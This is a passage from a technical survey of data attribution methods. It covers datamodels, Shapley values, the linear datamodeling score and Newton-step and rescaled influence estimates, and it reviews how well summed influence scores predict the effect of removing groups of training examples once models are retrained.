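The scores depend on how one samples the subsets, even when the data and the target stay the same. A close fit doesn't guarantee good predictions about removal. At p = 0.1 the linear fit explains 95% of the variance in the output, because small subsets rarely contain both copies, but it overstates the effect of removing both from the full dataset by 80%. At p = ½ the fit gets the pair exactly right, but only by coincidence, and it fails for larger groups. With ten copies, each has a weight of (1 − p)⁹, and removing all ten lowers the output by 1. The ten weights add up to only 0.02 at p = ½ and to 3.9 at p = 0.1. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic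 Approach to Data Attribution* warns that additive influence scores can over-count near-duplicates, but a datamodel can also under-count them, depending on the sampling.

Ilyas and colleagues saw a similar effect in one case with real images. A datamodel fitted to random tenths of CIFAR-10 gave its highest weights to several near-duplicates of a test image, while one fitted to random halves missed them. They suggest that smaller subsets reveal relationships that depend on larger groups of examples. In the example of the ten copies, a random half almost always contains some of them, so no single copy seems to matter. A random tenth often contains none, so adding one has a large effect.

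Saunshi and colleagues also give a formula for the average effect of deleting a group from a random training set. The average drop in the target is p times the sum of the group's weights, plus a correction from the terms of degree two and higher that involve only members of the group. The factor p appears because a random training set contains each member only with probability p. For the two duplicates at p = ½, the output is 1 in three cases out of four, so deleting both lowers it by ¾ on average. The weights account for ½ and the pair's interaction for the other ¼.

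Why, then, do linear datamodels fit real networks so well? Saunshi and colleagues suggest that it has to do with stability. If two training sets share many of their examples, one expects the resulting models to behave similarly. They measure this by multiplying the outputs of two models trained on correlated random subsets, averaging the product, and dividing by the average squared output. Call the result s(ρ), where ρ is 0 for independent subsets and 1 for identical ones. The share of the target that a linear function can't capture is then at most

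(1 − s(ρ)) / (1 − ρ²)

Measuring stability at a few values of ρ also gives a direct estimate of this share, and the number of models needed doesn't grow with dataset size. When Saunshi and colleagues tried this on 1,000 test examples, the estimated share was below 0.1 for almost half of them.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the share compares the error with the average squared output, which includes the constant term, instead of with the variance. For the two duplicates at p = ½, the share is (1/16)/(3/4), or about 0.08, even though the linear fit leaves a third of the variance unexplained. A test example with a large average margin can also have a low share because its constant term is large. This may partly explain why Saunshi and colleagues found that linear fits looked best where the models were confidently right or wrong, and much worse near the boundary between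 classes.

### Dividing up the value of the whole dataset

Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed using Shapley values to price data in *Data Shapley* (2019). Let V(A) be the performance of a model trained on A, where higher is better. Valuing an example by V(D) − V(D without i), its effect when removed alone, fails the conditions that they set for a fair valuation. Lloyd Shapley had worked out an alternative for cooperative games in 1953. Put the examples in a random order and add them to the training set one at a time. Then

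value of i = average over all orders of [V(examples up to and including i) − V(examples before i)]

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) links Data Shapley's popularity to its being the only method that satisfies a certain set of axioms. One of these axioms is called additivity, but it concerns sums of performance measures, not sums over a group of examples. If V is the sum of two performance measures, an example's value under V is the sum of its values under each.

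The values of all the examples add up to the value of the dataset for a simpler reason. In any one order, each increase starts where the previous one ended, so the increases add up to V(D) minus V of the empty set. This is true of every order, so it's also true of the average.

The same argument doesn't work for a group that is only part of the dataset. The group's removal effect measures what it contributes when it is added last. In a random order, the group's members are scattered among the other examples, and some are added before the data that would have made them redundant. For example, three reports of the same football score each have a Shapley value of 1/3, so two of them have a combined value of 2/3, even though removing those two changes nothing. For complementary data, Shapley values understate the removal effect. If two web pages are both necessary for an answer, each has a value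 of 1/2, but removing either one loses the whole answer.

One could instead treat a publisher's documents as a single source. *Data Shapley* allows a source to be one example or a set of them. But grouping documents changes the values. Suppose one publisher owns two of the three football reports and counts as one source. There are then two sources that can each supply the score, and each gets ½. The publisher's share falls from 2/3 to ½, although the documents and the model are the same.

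### Testing sums against retrained models

Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to test attribution methods against actual retraining. They draw 100 random subsets, each with half of the training data, and train five models on each to average out the randomness of training. For a given test example, they predict the output for each subset by adding up a method's scores over the subset's members. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between these 100 predictions and the 100 averaged model outputs, which compares only their rankings. They report the mean LDS over 2,000 test examples.

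The LDS compares rankings, so it doesn't detect errors of scale. Halving every score in a method halves every predicted removal effect but leaves the LDS unchanged. The first-order estimate for a simple average has this kind of error, because it is off by the same factor for every group of a given size.

Random subsets also make the test unlikely to reveal interactions within a coherent group. If a large dataset contains ten copies of a document, the chance that a random half contains none of them is about 1 in 1,024. Across all 100 subsets, the chance that at least one leaves out all ten is only about 9%. In the other 91% of tests, every retrained model was trained on at least one copy, so the test provides no information about what would happen without them. A method could give all ten copies a score of zero and do no worse on the test. The same problem affects larger groups whose documents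 repeat each other less exactly. A random half of the data contains about 500 of an author's 1,000 documents, give or take a few dozen, so the LDS provides little information about a model trained on none of them.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, question LDS on more general grounds. They show that in linear regression, even the exact effects of removing single examples can fail to add up to the group's effect, because removing similar examples together can amplify their effects while other combinations cancel. They ask whether a high LDS reflects a better method or closer alignment with an additive assumption that may be wrong, and they call for metrics that take context into account.

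The LDS partly meets this objection because it compares scores with the outputs of real retrained models. To do well, a method has to predict which datasets lead to higher outputs, and being additive isn't enough. But the test also requires one score per example and adds those scores up, so a method that estimates interactions can't use them. Park and colleagues describe the linear datamodel as an "oracle" for the LDS, because it fits additive scores directly to the outcomes that the metric tests. Developers have also begun to tune their methods to the metric. Park and colleagues choose the threshold for shrinking TRAK's scores by maximising the LDS, and Dagli and colleagues call the penalty that makes their steered responses additive "LDS regularization". Dagli and colleagues report that STRIDE had the highest LDS among the methods they compared for language-model pre-training. That is evidence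 of how well STRIDE ranks outcomes on the subsets in the test, not of how well it predicts the effect of removing all the work of one author.

Ilyas and colleagues provide better evidence that sums can work for coherent groups. For each test image, they removed between 10 and 1,280 training images, up to 2.6% of the dataset, and retrained. Some groups consisted of the images closest to the test image in a pre-trained network's representation. Across all the groups, the summed datamodel weights had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual effects on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a dataset of satellite images. Part of that correlation probably comes from mixing group sizes, since removing 1,280 relevant images usually does more than removing 10. The datamodels also predicted the margin, which suits additive scores better than a probability does. Still, a high correlation wasn't guaranteed, because the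 datamodels were fitted only to random subsets and the removed images were chosen for a particular test image.

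## How removing a group changes the curvature

First-order influence uses the full-data Hessian for every group. But removing a group also removes its contribution to the curvature, so the parameters move further than estimated. The effect of removing one example therefore depends on which other examples are removed with it. This is the first source of interaction.

### The Newton step

Let H_S be the sum of the second derivatives of the removed examples' losses at θ(D). The remaining training loss then has the Hessian H − H_S, and the Newton step estimate uses this matrix instead of H:

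θ(D∖S) − θ(D) ≈ (H − H_S)⁻¹ Σ_S g_i

The formula comes from replacing the remaining loss with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature at θ(D). The full training loss is flat at that point, so the remaining loss has a slope of −Σ_S g_i there. A quadratic with that slope and a curvature of H − H_S has its minimum at the formula's estimate. If the losses are already quadratic, as in linear regression with squared errors, the replacement changes nothing and the estimate equals the retrained parameters. This is why dividing by n − k gave the exact answer for the mean of ten numbers.

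Daryl Pregibon studied this estimate in 1981 for logistic regression, whose loss isn't quadratic. The simplest version has one parameter, θ, the log-odds of a positive label. Suppose there are 100 training examples, 50 positive and 50 negative, and no penalty. Training gives θ = 0, so the predicted probability p is 0.5. Each example contributes a curvature of p(1 − p) = 0.25, so the total curvature H is 25. Each positive example has a gradient of p − 1 = −0.5.

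Removing 20 positive examples leaves 30 positive and 50 negative, so retraining moves θ to log(30/50), or −0.511. The removed gradients sum to −10. First-order influence divides this sum by 25, the curvature of all 100 examples, and predicts −0.4. The Newton step divides it by 20, the curvature of the 80 remaining examples, and predicts −0.5.

| Estimate of the change in θ | Without 20 of the positives | Without 45 of the positives |
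|---|---|---|
| Actual change after retraining | −0.511 | −2.303 |
| Newton step | −0.500 | −1.636 |
| Sum of exact single removals | −0.404 | −0.909 |
| Sum of first-order influences | −0.400 | −0.900 |

As with the mean, adding up the exact effects of removing each example alone is hardly more accurate than adding up the first-order estimates, because each single removal takes away only 1% of the curvature.

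### Splitting the error

Koh and colleagues use the Newton step to divide the error of the summed influence into two parts:

Δ(S) − summed influence = [Δ(S) − Newton estimate] + [Newton estimate − summed influence]

The first bracket is the error from assuming that the curvature of the remaining data stays the same as the parameters move. The second is the error from ignoring the loss of the removed group's curvature. Removing 20 positives gives a total error of 0.111, of which the second part accounts for 0.100. Removing 45 gives a total of 1.40, split about equally between the two. The curvature of logistic loss falls as predictions become more certain, so the parameters move more easily after a large shift. Removing all 50 positives leaves only negative labels and no penalty to keep θ finite, so θ goes to minus infinity, while the Newton step only reaches −2.

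For convex losses with a penalty of ½λ‖θ‖², where λ sets the strength of regularisation, Koh and colleagues' Proposition 1 bounds the first bracket for a group of k examples:

|Δ(S) − Newton estimate| ≤ n k² C_f C_H C_ℓ² / (σ_min + λ)³

C_f is the steepest slope of the target, C_H measures how fast one example's curvature can change, and C_ℓ is the size of the largest single gradient. σ_min is the smallest curvature of the training loss in any direction, excluding the penalty. For quadratic losses, C_H and the bound are both zero.

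The proof bounds the slope of the remaining loss at the end of the Newton step. This slope would be zero if the curvature were constant. Otherwise, it grows at most with the square of the step's length, and the curvature of the remaining loss limits how far from the minimum a point with such a small slope can be. Squaring the step's length gives k² and two of the three powers in the denominator, and converting slope to distance gives the third.

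The σ_min in the denominator makes the bound too small. Koh and colleagues measure it on all the data at the trained parameters, but the remaining data can have much less curvature, especially after the parameters have moved. In the example with 45 positives removed, and with a negligible penalty added to satisfy the proposition's assumptions, the bound is about 0.31 while the actual gap is 0.67. A denominator of λ³ is safe because the penalty remains no matter which examples are removed, but it makes the bound enormous when λ is small.

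Proposition 2 describes the second bracket. It uses the matrix

A = H^(−½) H_S H^(−½)

Multiplying by H^(−½) on both sides rescales the parameters so that the full training loss has a curvature of 1 in every direction. The eigenvalues of A are then the shares of the curvature that the group supplies in different directions, each between 0 and 1. Apart from terms that come from the curvature of the target,

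Newton estimate − summed influence = ∇fᵀ H^(−½) [(I − A)⁻¹ − I] H^(−½) Σ_S g_i

where I is the identity matrix. In a direction where the group supplies a share s of the curvature, first-order influence gets the movement too small by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The factor is 1.01 when s is 1%, 2 when s is half, and 100 when s is 99%. What matters is therefore the group's share of the curvature in the directions that its own gradients point in, which can be very different from its share of the dataset.

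On most of the datasets that Koh and colleagues tested with logistic regression, the Newton estimate was close to the result of retraining, even where the summed influence was far off. In those cases, the summed influence was wrong mainly because it leaves out the change in curvature caused by removing the group.

### Removing identical copies

In a linear model such as logistic regression, an example with features x affects the loss only through the prediction θᵀx. Its gradient is a multiple of x, and its matrix of second derivatives is c x xᵀ, where c is the curvature of its loss as a function of the prediction. In logistic regression c = p(1 − p). The example's leverage is

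h = c xᵀ H⁻¹ x

An example's leverage is the share of the curvature in its own direction that the example supplies. Unusual examples have high leverage because few others constrain the model in the same direction. Leverage is low for an example that the model already predicts with near certainty, because such an example adds almost no curvature.

Now remove k identical copies of the example. The remaining Hessian is H − kc x xᵀ. Multiplying it by H⁻¹x gives

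(H − kc x xᵀ) H⁻¹x = x − kc x (xᵀH⁻¹x) = (1 − kh) x

so that

(H − kc x xᵀ)⁻¹ x = H⁻¹x / (1 − kh)

The left-hand side is the direction of the Newton step and H⁻¹x is the direction of the first-order estimate. They are the same, and only the length differs. If the target is linear in the parameters, such as the model's score for a test example, it follows that

joint effect = summed influence / (1 − kh)

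Koh and colleagues prove this as Proposition 4. It gives the Newton estimate in general, and the exact effect of removal when the loss is quadratic. The table shows the results for a leverage of 0.18, in units of the first-order influence of one copy.

| Copies removed (k) | Share of the curvature removed (kh) | Summed influence | Joint effect | Joint effect ÷ summed influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
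| 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 2 | 3.13 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 3 | 6.52 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 4 | 14.29 | 3.57 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 5 | 50.00 | 10.00 |

The copies are interchangeable, but each removal has a larger effect than the one before. Removing the first moves the target by 1.22, and removing the fifth moves it by 35.7, because once four are gone the remaining data hardly constrains the model in that direction. There can be at most five copies, since six would supply 108% of the curvature.

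The factor depends only on the product kh. If an example has a leverage of 0.001 and appears in 900 copies, first-order influence is accurate to within about 0.1% for removing one copy but underestimates the effect of removing all 900 by a factor of ten. Accurate estimates for single examples are therefore no evidence that estimates for groups will be accurate. The same formula applies to the rare word in nine documents, where each document had a leverage of 0.1 and the factor was also 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

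The formula also explains why first-order sums usually underestimate. In a convex model the removed share kh lies between 0 and 1, so dividing by 1 − kh enlarges the estimate without changing its sign. For mixed groups, Koh and colleagues prove a similar result when the target is self-loss, whose slope is the group's own summed gradient. Each direction then contributes a squared gradient component times a positive number, so the contributions can't cancel. Up to terms that shrink with the cube of the penalty, influence therefore underestimates the increase in self-loss for any group. Earlier researchers had noticed such a bias when they used influence to approximate leave-one-out cross-validation.

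### When stronger regularisation helps

A penalty adds curvature λ, which remains when any group is removed. If σ_max is the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction, not counting the penalty, then no group contributes more than σ_max/(σ_max + λ) of the total curvature. For identical copies, the joint effect is therefore at most 1 + σ_max/λ times the summed influence. As λ grows, this bound approaches 1 and the summed influence becomes accurate.

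A stronger penalty helps most when the removed group is the model's main source of information about something, because little else constrains the model there. In the table's last row, the five copies supply 0.9 units of curvature and everything else supplies 0.1. Adding 0.9 units of penalty, with the copies' own curvature held fixed, raises the remaining curvature from 0.1 to 1 and the total from 1 to 1.9, so the factor drops from 10 to 1.9. If other examples had supplied 100 units in that direction, the factor would already have been 1.009, and the extra penalty would have made no visible difference.

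Koh and colleagues retrained their models with a range of penalties and found that the correlation between summed influence and actual effects generally rose with λ. However, each penalty produces a different model. A stronger penalty makes the model less sensitive to its data, so removing a group has a smaller effect, and the estimates are of little use for understanding the weakly regularised model that someone wants to study. People usually choose λ for predictive accuracy, and the values Koh and colleagues chose this way were small compared with σ_max. The guaranteed limit of 1 + σ_max/λ was therefore large, and much looser than the relationship they observed.

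### Wrong signs and wrong rankings

Underestimation would be a fairly harmless fault if the sum always had the right sign and ranked groups correctly. Neither holds in general.

Suppose a linear regression has two parameters and squared errors, scaled so that the curvature is 1 in each parameter's direction. The training set includes five copies of an example that affects only θ₁, each with a leverage of 0.18, and five copies of another that affects only θ₂, each with a leverage of 0.02. Removing any one of these ten copies has a first-order influence of +0.2 on the parameter it affects. The attribution target is θ₁ − 2θ₂.

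- The first-order sums are +1 for each parameter, so the predicted change in the target is 1 − 2 = −1.
- Retraining without all ten moves θ₁ by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and θ₂ by 1/(1 − 0.1) = 1.11, so the target rises by 7.8.
- The exact effects of removing each example alone add up to 1.22 and 1.02, which makes the predicted change −0.8.

In this case, adding up the exact effects of removing each example alone gives the wrong sign for the group's effect. Removing the group reduces the curvature, which makes the parameters move ten times as far as predicted in one direction and hardly any farther in the other. The overall movement therefore points in a different direction from the predicted one, and a target that depends on the difference between the two components can rise or fall.

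Koh and colleagues show that whenever the first-order shift and the Newton shift point in different directions, then for any pair of values, such as 0 and 100, there is a test example on which the two estimates take those values. They demonstrated this with 120 points from two overlapping clusters in 60 dimensions and a very weak penalty. They calculated both shifts for every pair of points, picked the 120 pairs with the largest angle between the shifts, and then solved for a test point that made the two sets of estimates roughly uncorrelated. For some pairs, the estimates had opposite signs. Because Koh and colleagues chose these pairs adversarially, the experiment proves that failures exist but does not measure how common they are.

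Summed influences can rank groups in the wrong order even when every sign is right. In the two-parameter example, let the target be θ₁ + θ₂. The first five examples have a summed influence of 1, and removing only them has an actual effect of 10. The other five also have a summed influence of 1, but removing only them has an actual effect of 1.11. If each of the other five had an influence of 0.3 instead of 0.2, their summed influence would be 1.5 and their actual effect 1.67, so the group with the larger sum would have a much smaller effect.

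Koh and colleagues built a similar dataset with repeated points on two perpendicular axes. They set the points' distances from the origin so that the factor 1/(1 − kh) grew quickly on one axis and slowly on the other. When they plotted the summed influences against the Newton estimates, the groups fell on two separate lines, with little correlation overall. This time they tested every possible group of copies of a single point, so the failure didn't depend on picking unusual groups, though it did depend on building a dataset in which the leverages differ a lot.

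### Rescaling each score

The Newton step avoids these errors but needs a new inverse Hessian for every group, and its estimates don't add up. In 2025 Rubinstein and Hopkins proposed a compromise called rescaled influence. It makes a separate Newton step for each example, as if that example were the only one to leave, and adds up the results:

θ(D∖S) − θ(D) ≈ Σ_S (H − H_i)⁻¹ g_i

Here H_i is the matrix of second derivatives of example i's loss. In a linear model, the formula for identical copies with k = 1 turns this into a simple correction of the usual score:

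rescaled influence of i = first-order influence of i / (1 − h_i)

The correction needs no further matrix inversions, because one product of H⁻¹ with the example's features gives the leverage. The correction also doesn't depend on which group the example belongs to, so the scores are still additive. In Rubinstein and Hopkins' experiments, the extra running time was negligible.

Each of the five copies has a leverage of 0.18, so rescaled influence multiplies each score by 1/0.82 = 1.22. The rescaled scores sum to 6.1, but the joint effect is 50. Rescaling corrects the error in the estimate for each single example but doesn't account for the interaction between examples. For the 20 positive labels in the logistic example, each with a leverage of 0.01, it gives −0.404, which matches the sum of the exact effects of single removals to three decimal places. In effect, rescaled influence calculates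 that sum with little compute.

How much the leverage correction improves on ordinary influence depends on the number of parameters. In a linear model with d parameters, the leverages of all n training examples add up to at most d, so their average is at most d/n. One of Rubinstein and Hopkins' datasets has 40,000 film reviews and 512 features, so the average leverage can't exceed 0.013, and the correction for a typical review is around 1% or less. Their spam dataset has 4,137 emails and 3,294 features, which allows an average leverage of up to 0.80. A leverage of 0.80 would multiply a score by five.

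Rubinstein and Hopkins use the rescaling factor to explain why summed influence tends to rank groups correctly while underestimating their effects, a question Koh and colleagues had left open. If most examples have similar leverage, the rescaled scores are roughly the ordinary scores times a constant greater than 1. So where rescaled sums are close to the true effects, ordinary sums will be too small but in the right order. This is a plausible explanation for groups whose members are largely unrelated, but it can't explain a correlation for groups like the copies, where rescaled sums are themselves far from the true effects.

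### When examples barely overlap

Rubinstein and Hopkins also prove when rescaled influence should be close to the Newton step. Their central assumption is incoherence, which means that different examples bear on nearly unrelated directions. For every pair of different examples i and j, they require

‖H_i^(½) H⁻¹ H_j^(½)‖ ≤ δ  and  ‖H_i^(½) H⁻¹ g_j‖ ≤ ε

for some small δ and ε. In a linear model, the first quantity measures the overlap of the two examples' directions in the same units as leverage. For two identical copies it equals their leverage, and for examples that bear on separate parameters it is zero. The second quantity measures how strongly example j's gradient pushes in the direction where example i supplies curvature.

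Three more constants enter the result. No example has a leverage above 1 − 1/C_R, no rescaled gradient H^(−½)g_i is longer than C_ℓ, and η limits how strongly the target depends on any one example's direction. Theorem 3.1 then says that for groups of at most 1/(2δC_R) examples,

|∇fᵀ(Newton shift − rescaled shift)| ≤ k² η (1 + 2C_R)(ε + C_R C_ℓ δ)

The k² comes from the number of pairs of examples in the group. Rescaled influence accounts for the curvature lost in each example's own direction when that example is removed, but for each of the k members it omits the curvature lost by removing the others. Incoherence keeps each of these omitted contributions small. The limit on group size prevents the group's removal from eliminating nearly all the curvature in any direction. Otherwise the omitted terms would compound, as they do in the last rows of the table.

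For the copies with a leverage of 0.18, δ is at least 0.18 and C_R is at least 1.22, so the theorem covers groups of at most two. The sum is very inaccurate for three or more copies, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The theorem allows much larger groups when the examples are unrelated. Rubinstein and Hopkins informally analyze a linear regression with randomly drawn normal features. There δ and ε are about √d/n, so the theorem allows groups of up to about n/√d examples, and the error is small compared with the effect for groups well below that size. They compare this with the guarantee that Giordano and colleagues proved for ordinary influence, which in the same setting requires groups smaller than about n/d². With 10,000 examples and 100 features, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem's limit is 1,000 examples and the limit for ordinary influence is one. These limits reflect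 what researchers have proved, and ordinary influence may do better than its guarantee. The theorem also doesn't bound the distance from the Newton step to the retrained model.

### How the error grows with group size and dimension

In 2026 Rubinstein and Hopkins studied that distance. Earlier proofs, including Koh and colleagues', assume that the loss on the remaining data is well curved everywhere. Logistic regression without a penalty violates this assumption because its curvature decays exponentially as the parameters grow. Adding a penalty restores the assumption, but the penalties that give the best predictions are so weak that the resulting bound is useless. With the usual penalty, the bound grows in proportion to k²n/d², so more data makes it worse.

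Their own theorem needs a lower bound on the curvature only near the end of the Newton step. Suppose the remaining loss has a curvature of at least 1/C within a distance r of that endpoint, and its slope at the endpoint is at most m. In any direction away from the endpoint, the slope rises by at least 1/C per unit of distance, so if Cm is less than r, the loss is increasing by the time the distance exceeds Cm. The remaining loss must therefore have a minimum within Cm of the endpoint. For a convex loss, this minimum is the retrained model. The theorem bounds m by tracking how the Hessian changes along the step, instead of in every direction.

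Rubinstein and Hopkins apply the theorem to logistic regression with normally distributed features, where k and d are both far smaller than √n. This is the same model they use for their bounds for random and worst-case groups. They also assume that the best model's parameter vector has a moderate length. The table gives the sizes of the resulting parameter errors, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They prove matching upper and lower bounds for the first two rows, but only upper bounds for the last two.

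| Distance between | Average over random groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step and retraining | kd / n² | (k² + kd) / n² |
| First-order sum and Newton step | (k^(3/2) d^(1/2) + k^(1/2) d^(3/2)) / n² | (k² + k^(1/2) d^(3/2)) / n² |
| Rescaled influence and Newton step | (kd + k^(3/2) d^(1/2)) / n² | (k² + kd) / n² |
| Doubly rescaled influence and Newton step | kd / n² | (k² + kd) / n² |

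For random groups, the Newton step's error grows in proportion to both the group size and the dimension. The first-order error has two terms, and it grows with the 1.5th power of the group size when the group is larger than the dimension, and with the 1.5th power of the dimension when the dimension is larger. With group size and dimension fixed, doubling the dataset cuts both errors to about a quarter.

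These terms are easier to understand as fractions of the effect. A random group typically moves the parameters by about √(kd)/n. Dividing by this, the relative error of the first-order sum is about

k/n + d/n

The first term is the share of the curvature that the group removes, which is the same shortfall as in the mean example. The second is the average leverage. Rescaled influence corrects for the leverage but not for the group's share, so for large random groups it still falls short by about k/n. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore suggest multiplying the rescaled sum by n/(n − k), and call the result doubly rescaled influence. In the example with 20 positive labels, this changes the estimate from −0.404 to −0.505, and the actual change is −0.511. The multiplier is the same for every group of a given size, so we can still find the highest-scoring group by adding up scores. But it doesn't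 fix the estimate for a coherent group. For five copies in a dataset of 1,000 examples, it raises the factor from 1.22 to 1.23, when the correct factor is 10.

The Newton step is clearly the better estimate when the dimension d is much larger than the group size k. For random groups, the first-order error is then larger by a factor of about √(d/k), or roughly ten when there are 100 parameters per removed example. The Newton step is also better for random groups much larger than the dimension, by a factor of about √(k/d). When k and d are similar, the two errors are of the same order, so the scaling laws don't show which method is closer to retraining. They also don't show this for the worst group once k exceeds d, because both errors then grow as k²/n².

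Under these assumptions, even the worst group of k examples can remove only a tiny share of the curvature in any direction, so rescaled influence does almost as well as the Newton step on adversarially chosen groups. The result doesn't cover clusters of near-copies or rare words. The assumptions also keep all the errors small. In a dataset of a million examples, k and d must both be far below 1,000, so the relative error of the first-order sum for a random group is well below 0.2%, ignoring the constants and logarithms that the laws leave out.

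Rubinstein and Hopkins expect the laws for random groups to hold much more widely, up to group sizes and dimensions that are a fixed fraction of n. Their simulation with 65,536 examples and 512 parameters, twice the square root of n, gives some support for this. When many random examples were removed, the Newton step and doubly rescaled influence were both substantially more accurate than the other two methods. For adversarial groups, they conjecture an additional Newton error of k²d^(3/2)/n³. An adversary could produce this error by removing examples that all push the parameters towards one retained example, whose curvature then changes quickly.

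These bounds matter for machine unlearning. Methods with provable guarantees add random noise to the estimated parameters to hide the estimate's error, and the amount of noise depends on the best available bound. A loose bound means more noise and a worse model, even if the estimate is accurate.

The theory gives much weaker guarantees for neural networks. When the loss isn't convex, the theorem still guarantees that the loss on the remaining data has a minimum near the end of the Newton step, but Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that a training algorithm may not find that minimum. They also note that they measure only the length of the error, not its direction. Even a small error can reverse the sign of a predicted effect if the target depends on the direction in which the estimate is wrong.

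## How accurate the sum is when models are retrained

Bounds and constructed datasets show only how wrong a first-order sum can be. To measure its typical error, researchers choose a group, retrain the model without it, and compare the result with the prediction. Koh and colleagues ran what they believed were the first such tests on groups making up a sizeable fraction of a dataset.

### Retraining without 1,700 groups

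They used five datasets, and trained logistic regression (or its version for more than two classes) on each.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Predict hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 |
| Enron | Detect spam | 4,137 | 3,289 |
| Dogfish | Tell photos of dogs from photos of fish | 1,800 | 2,048 |
| MNIST | Recognise handwritten digits | 55,000 | 784 |
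| CDR | Decide whether a sentence says that a chemical causes a disease | 24,177 | 328 |

The loss of these models is convex, and with a penalty it has a single minimum. Retraining on the same data therefore always gives the same model, so any gap between the prediction and the result of retraining is an error in the prediction.

Koh and colleagues tried to make the approximation fail by building groups that would change the model a lot. Five of their seven methods produced one group at each of 100 sizes, evenly spaced from 0.25% to 25% of the data: examples with similar values of one feature, examples from a cluster of similar inputs, examples from a cluster of similar gradients, random examples from one class, and random examples from the whole dataset. For the other two methods, they picked six test examples and, for each one, drew 100 groups from the training examples with the largest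 positive influence on its loss and 100 from those with the largest negative influence. This produced 1,700 groups per dataset, or slightly fewer for MNIST, where no class is big enough to fill the largest single-class groups.

The targets were a test example's score, its loss, and self-loss. Across all datasets and targets, the Spearman correlation between summed influences and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. The sums predicted the size of the effects much less accurately. They were usually too small, and the errors could be large in both absolute and relative terms.

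Influence underestimated the actual effect except for groups with a negative influence on test loss, an exception explained by the curvature of the loss. If a test example has a score of 0, its logistic loss is 0.69 and falls by ½ per unit of score. Even if influence predicts the change in score perfectly, the linear approximation gets the change in loss wrong. Removing a group that lowers the score by 2 raises the loss by 1.43, but the predicted rise is only 1. Removing a group that raises the score by 2 lowers the loss by only 0.57, but the predicted fall is 1, which would make the loss negative. Because of the curvature, the actual loss is always higher than the linear approximation, so increases are larger than predicted and decreases are smaller.

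Koh and colleagues recommend choosing a target with little curvature, such as the score, or calculating the loss at the estimated parameters instead of linearising it. For one test example in a linear model, the second option adds almost no computation, because one can add up the influences on the score and convert the total into a loss. However, the converted estimate is no longer additive.

### Labelling functions and crowdworkers

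Two further tests used naturally occurring groups. The labels in the CDR dataset come from 28 labelling functions, each of which gives only positive or only negative labels and skips the remaining sentences. Across functions, the summed influence of a function's labels had a rank correlation of 1 with the actual effect of removing them.

This was probably an easy case. A function's influence increased with the number of sentences it labelled, but not with its accuracy. Koh and colleagues attribute this at least partly to class balance, since removing a function with many positive labels makes the model better on negative test sentences and worse on positive ones. If so, counting each function's labels, with opposite signs for positive and negative labels, would predict much of the ranking.

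The correlation between summed influences and actual effects was lower, at 0.77 to 0.86, when examples were grouped by the crowdworker who wrote them. This test used MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that agree, contradict each other or do neither, in which 380 workers wrote the second sentences. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict the worker's influence. The model was also weak, classifying 50.4% of test pairs correctly, compared with 64.7% for a small neural network on the same task.

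The worker who wrote 35,000 examples had a large negative influence, and Koh and colleagues say that retraining confirmed the direction of that influence. But their descriptions of the direction conflict. They write in the main text that removing the examples makes test performance worse, and in the appendix that the examples lower performance on many genres of text.

### Group size can produce a high correlation

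The largest constructed groups were a hundred times the size of the smallest. This range of sizes produces some correlation by itself, as in the datamodel tests on groups of 10 to 1,280 images.

Group size alone can produce a high rank correlation with actual effects. Suppose group sizes are spread evenly from 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and each group's actual effect is its size multiplied by an average effect per example, which varies between 1 and 2 independently of size. Ranking the groups by size then gives a Spearman correlation of about 0.95 with their actual effects, even though size can't predict which of two equally large groups has the greater effect.

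For test scores and losses, the real task was harder than this, because some groups helped and others hurt, and which a group did can't be predicted from its size. For self-loss, size could account for much of the correlation, because removing examples never lowers the model's total loss on them, so every effect has the same sign.

Koh and colleagues knew that group size could make the results misleading. Among groups chosen for high influence, larger ones tend to have a lower average influence because they have to include lower-ranked examples. They therefore drew some of the small groups from wider pools, so that the data included small groups with both high and low averages. But they report no correlations among groups of equal size, and their design left little data for calculating them, since five of the seven methods produced only one group at each size. The crowdworker result is better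 evidence that sums can rank coherent groups for reasons other than size.

### Uses that need more than a ranking

A correct ranking is enough to decide which source to inspect first or which labelling function to rewrite, but not to divide money among data suppliers. Suppose removing the data of each of three suppliers in turn would raise the test loss by 1, 2 and 20, and the summed influences are 0.9, 1.6 and 4. The sums rank the suppliers correctly, but payments in proportion to them would give the third supplier 62% of the money, when its share of the three actual effects is 87%. The shares would be right if every sum were too small by the same factor, but here the factors differ.

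The size of an effect also matters when a decision depends on a threshold. For example, a model might approve loans that score above 0 and give one applicant a 3. If removing one bank's records is predicted to change that score by −2, the approval seems safe. But if the actual change is −5, the loan is denied, and the ranking of groups would not reveal this.

### Rescaled influence and the Newton step

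In 2025, Rubinstein and Hopkins ran similar tests on three estimators: ordinary influence, rescaled influence, and the Newton step. They kept the Dogfish and Enron datasets and added three others, which involved telling cats from dogs, cars from trucks, and natural sounds from artificial ones. For the images and sounds, a pre-trained network with fixed parameters produced the features, and logistic regression classified them. They removed 0.1% to 5% of the training examples, in random groups, clusters, and groups chosen for high influence.

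They also calculated each target at the estimated parameters instead of linearising it, so any remaining error came from the estimated parameters and not from the curvature of the target. They saw little difference when they linearised the target as well.

Rescaled influence closely matched the results of retraining in nearly every setting and agreed with the Newton step, while ordinary influence was typically too small. Rubinstein and Hopkins plot these results but do not report numerical errors, so it is hard to say how much rescaling reduced the error. They note that rescaled influence was still imperfect on the sound dataset.

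Rescaled sums contain no interactions, so where they match retraining, the members' single effects nearly add up, and the error in ordinary influence comes from estimating those effects badly. In the earlier example with 10,000 numbers, by contrast, interaction caused nearly all of the error. The models here had far more parameters per example, which raises the leverages, and the groups were small.

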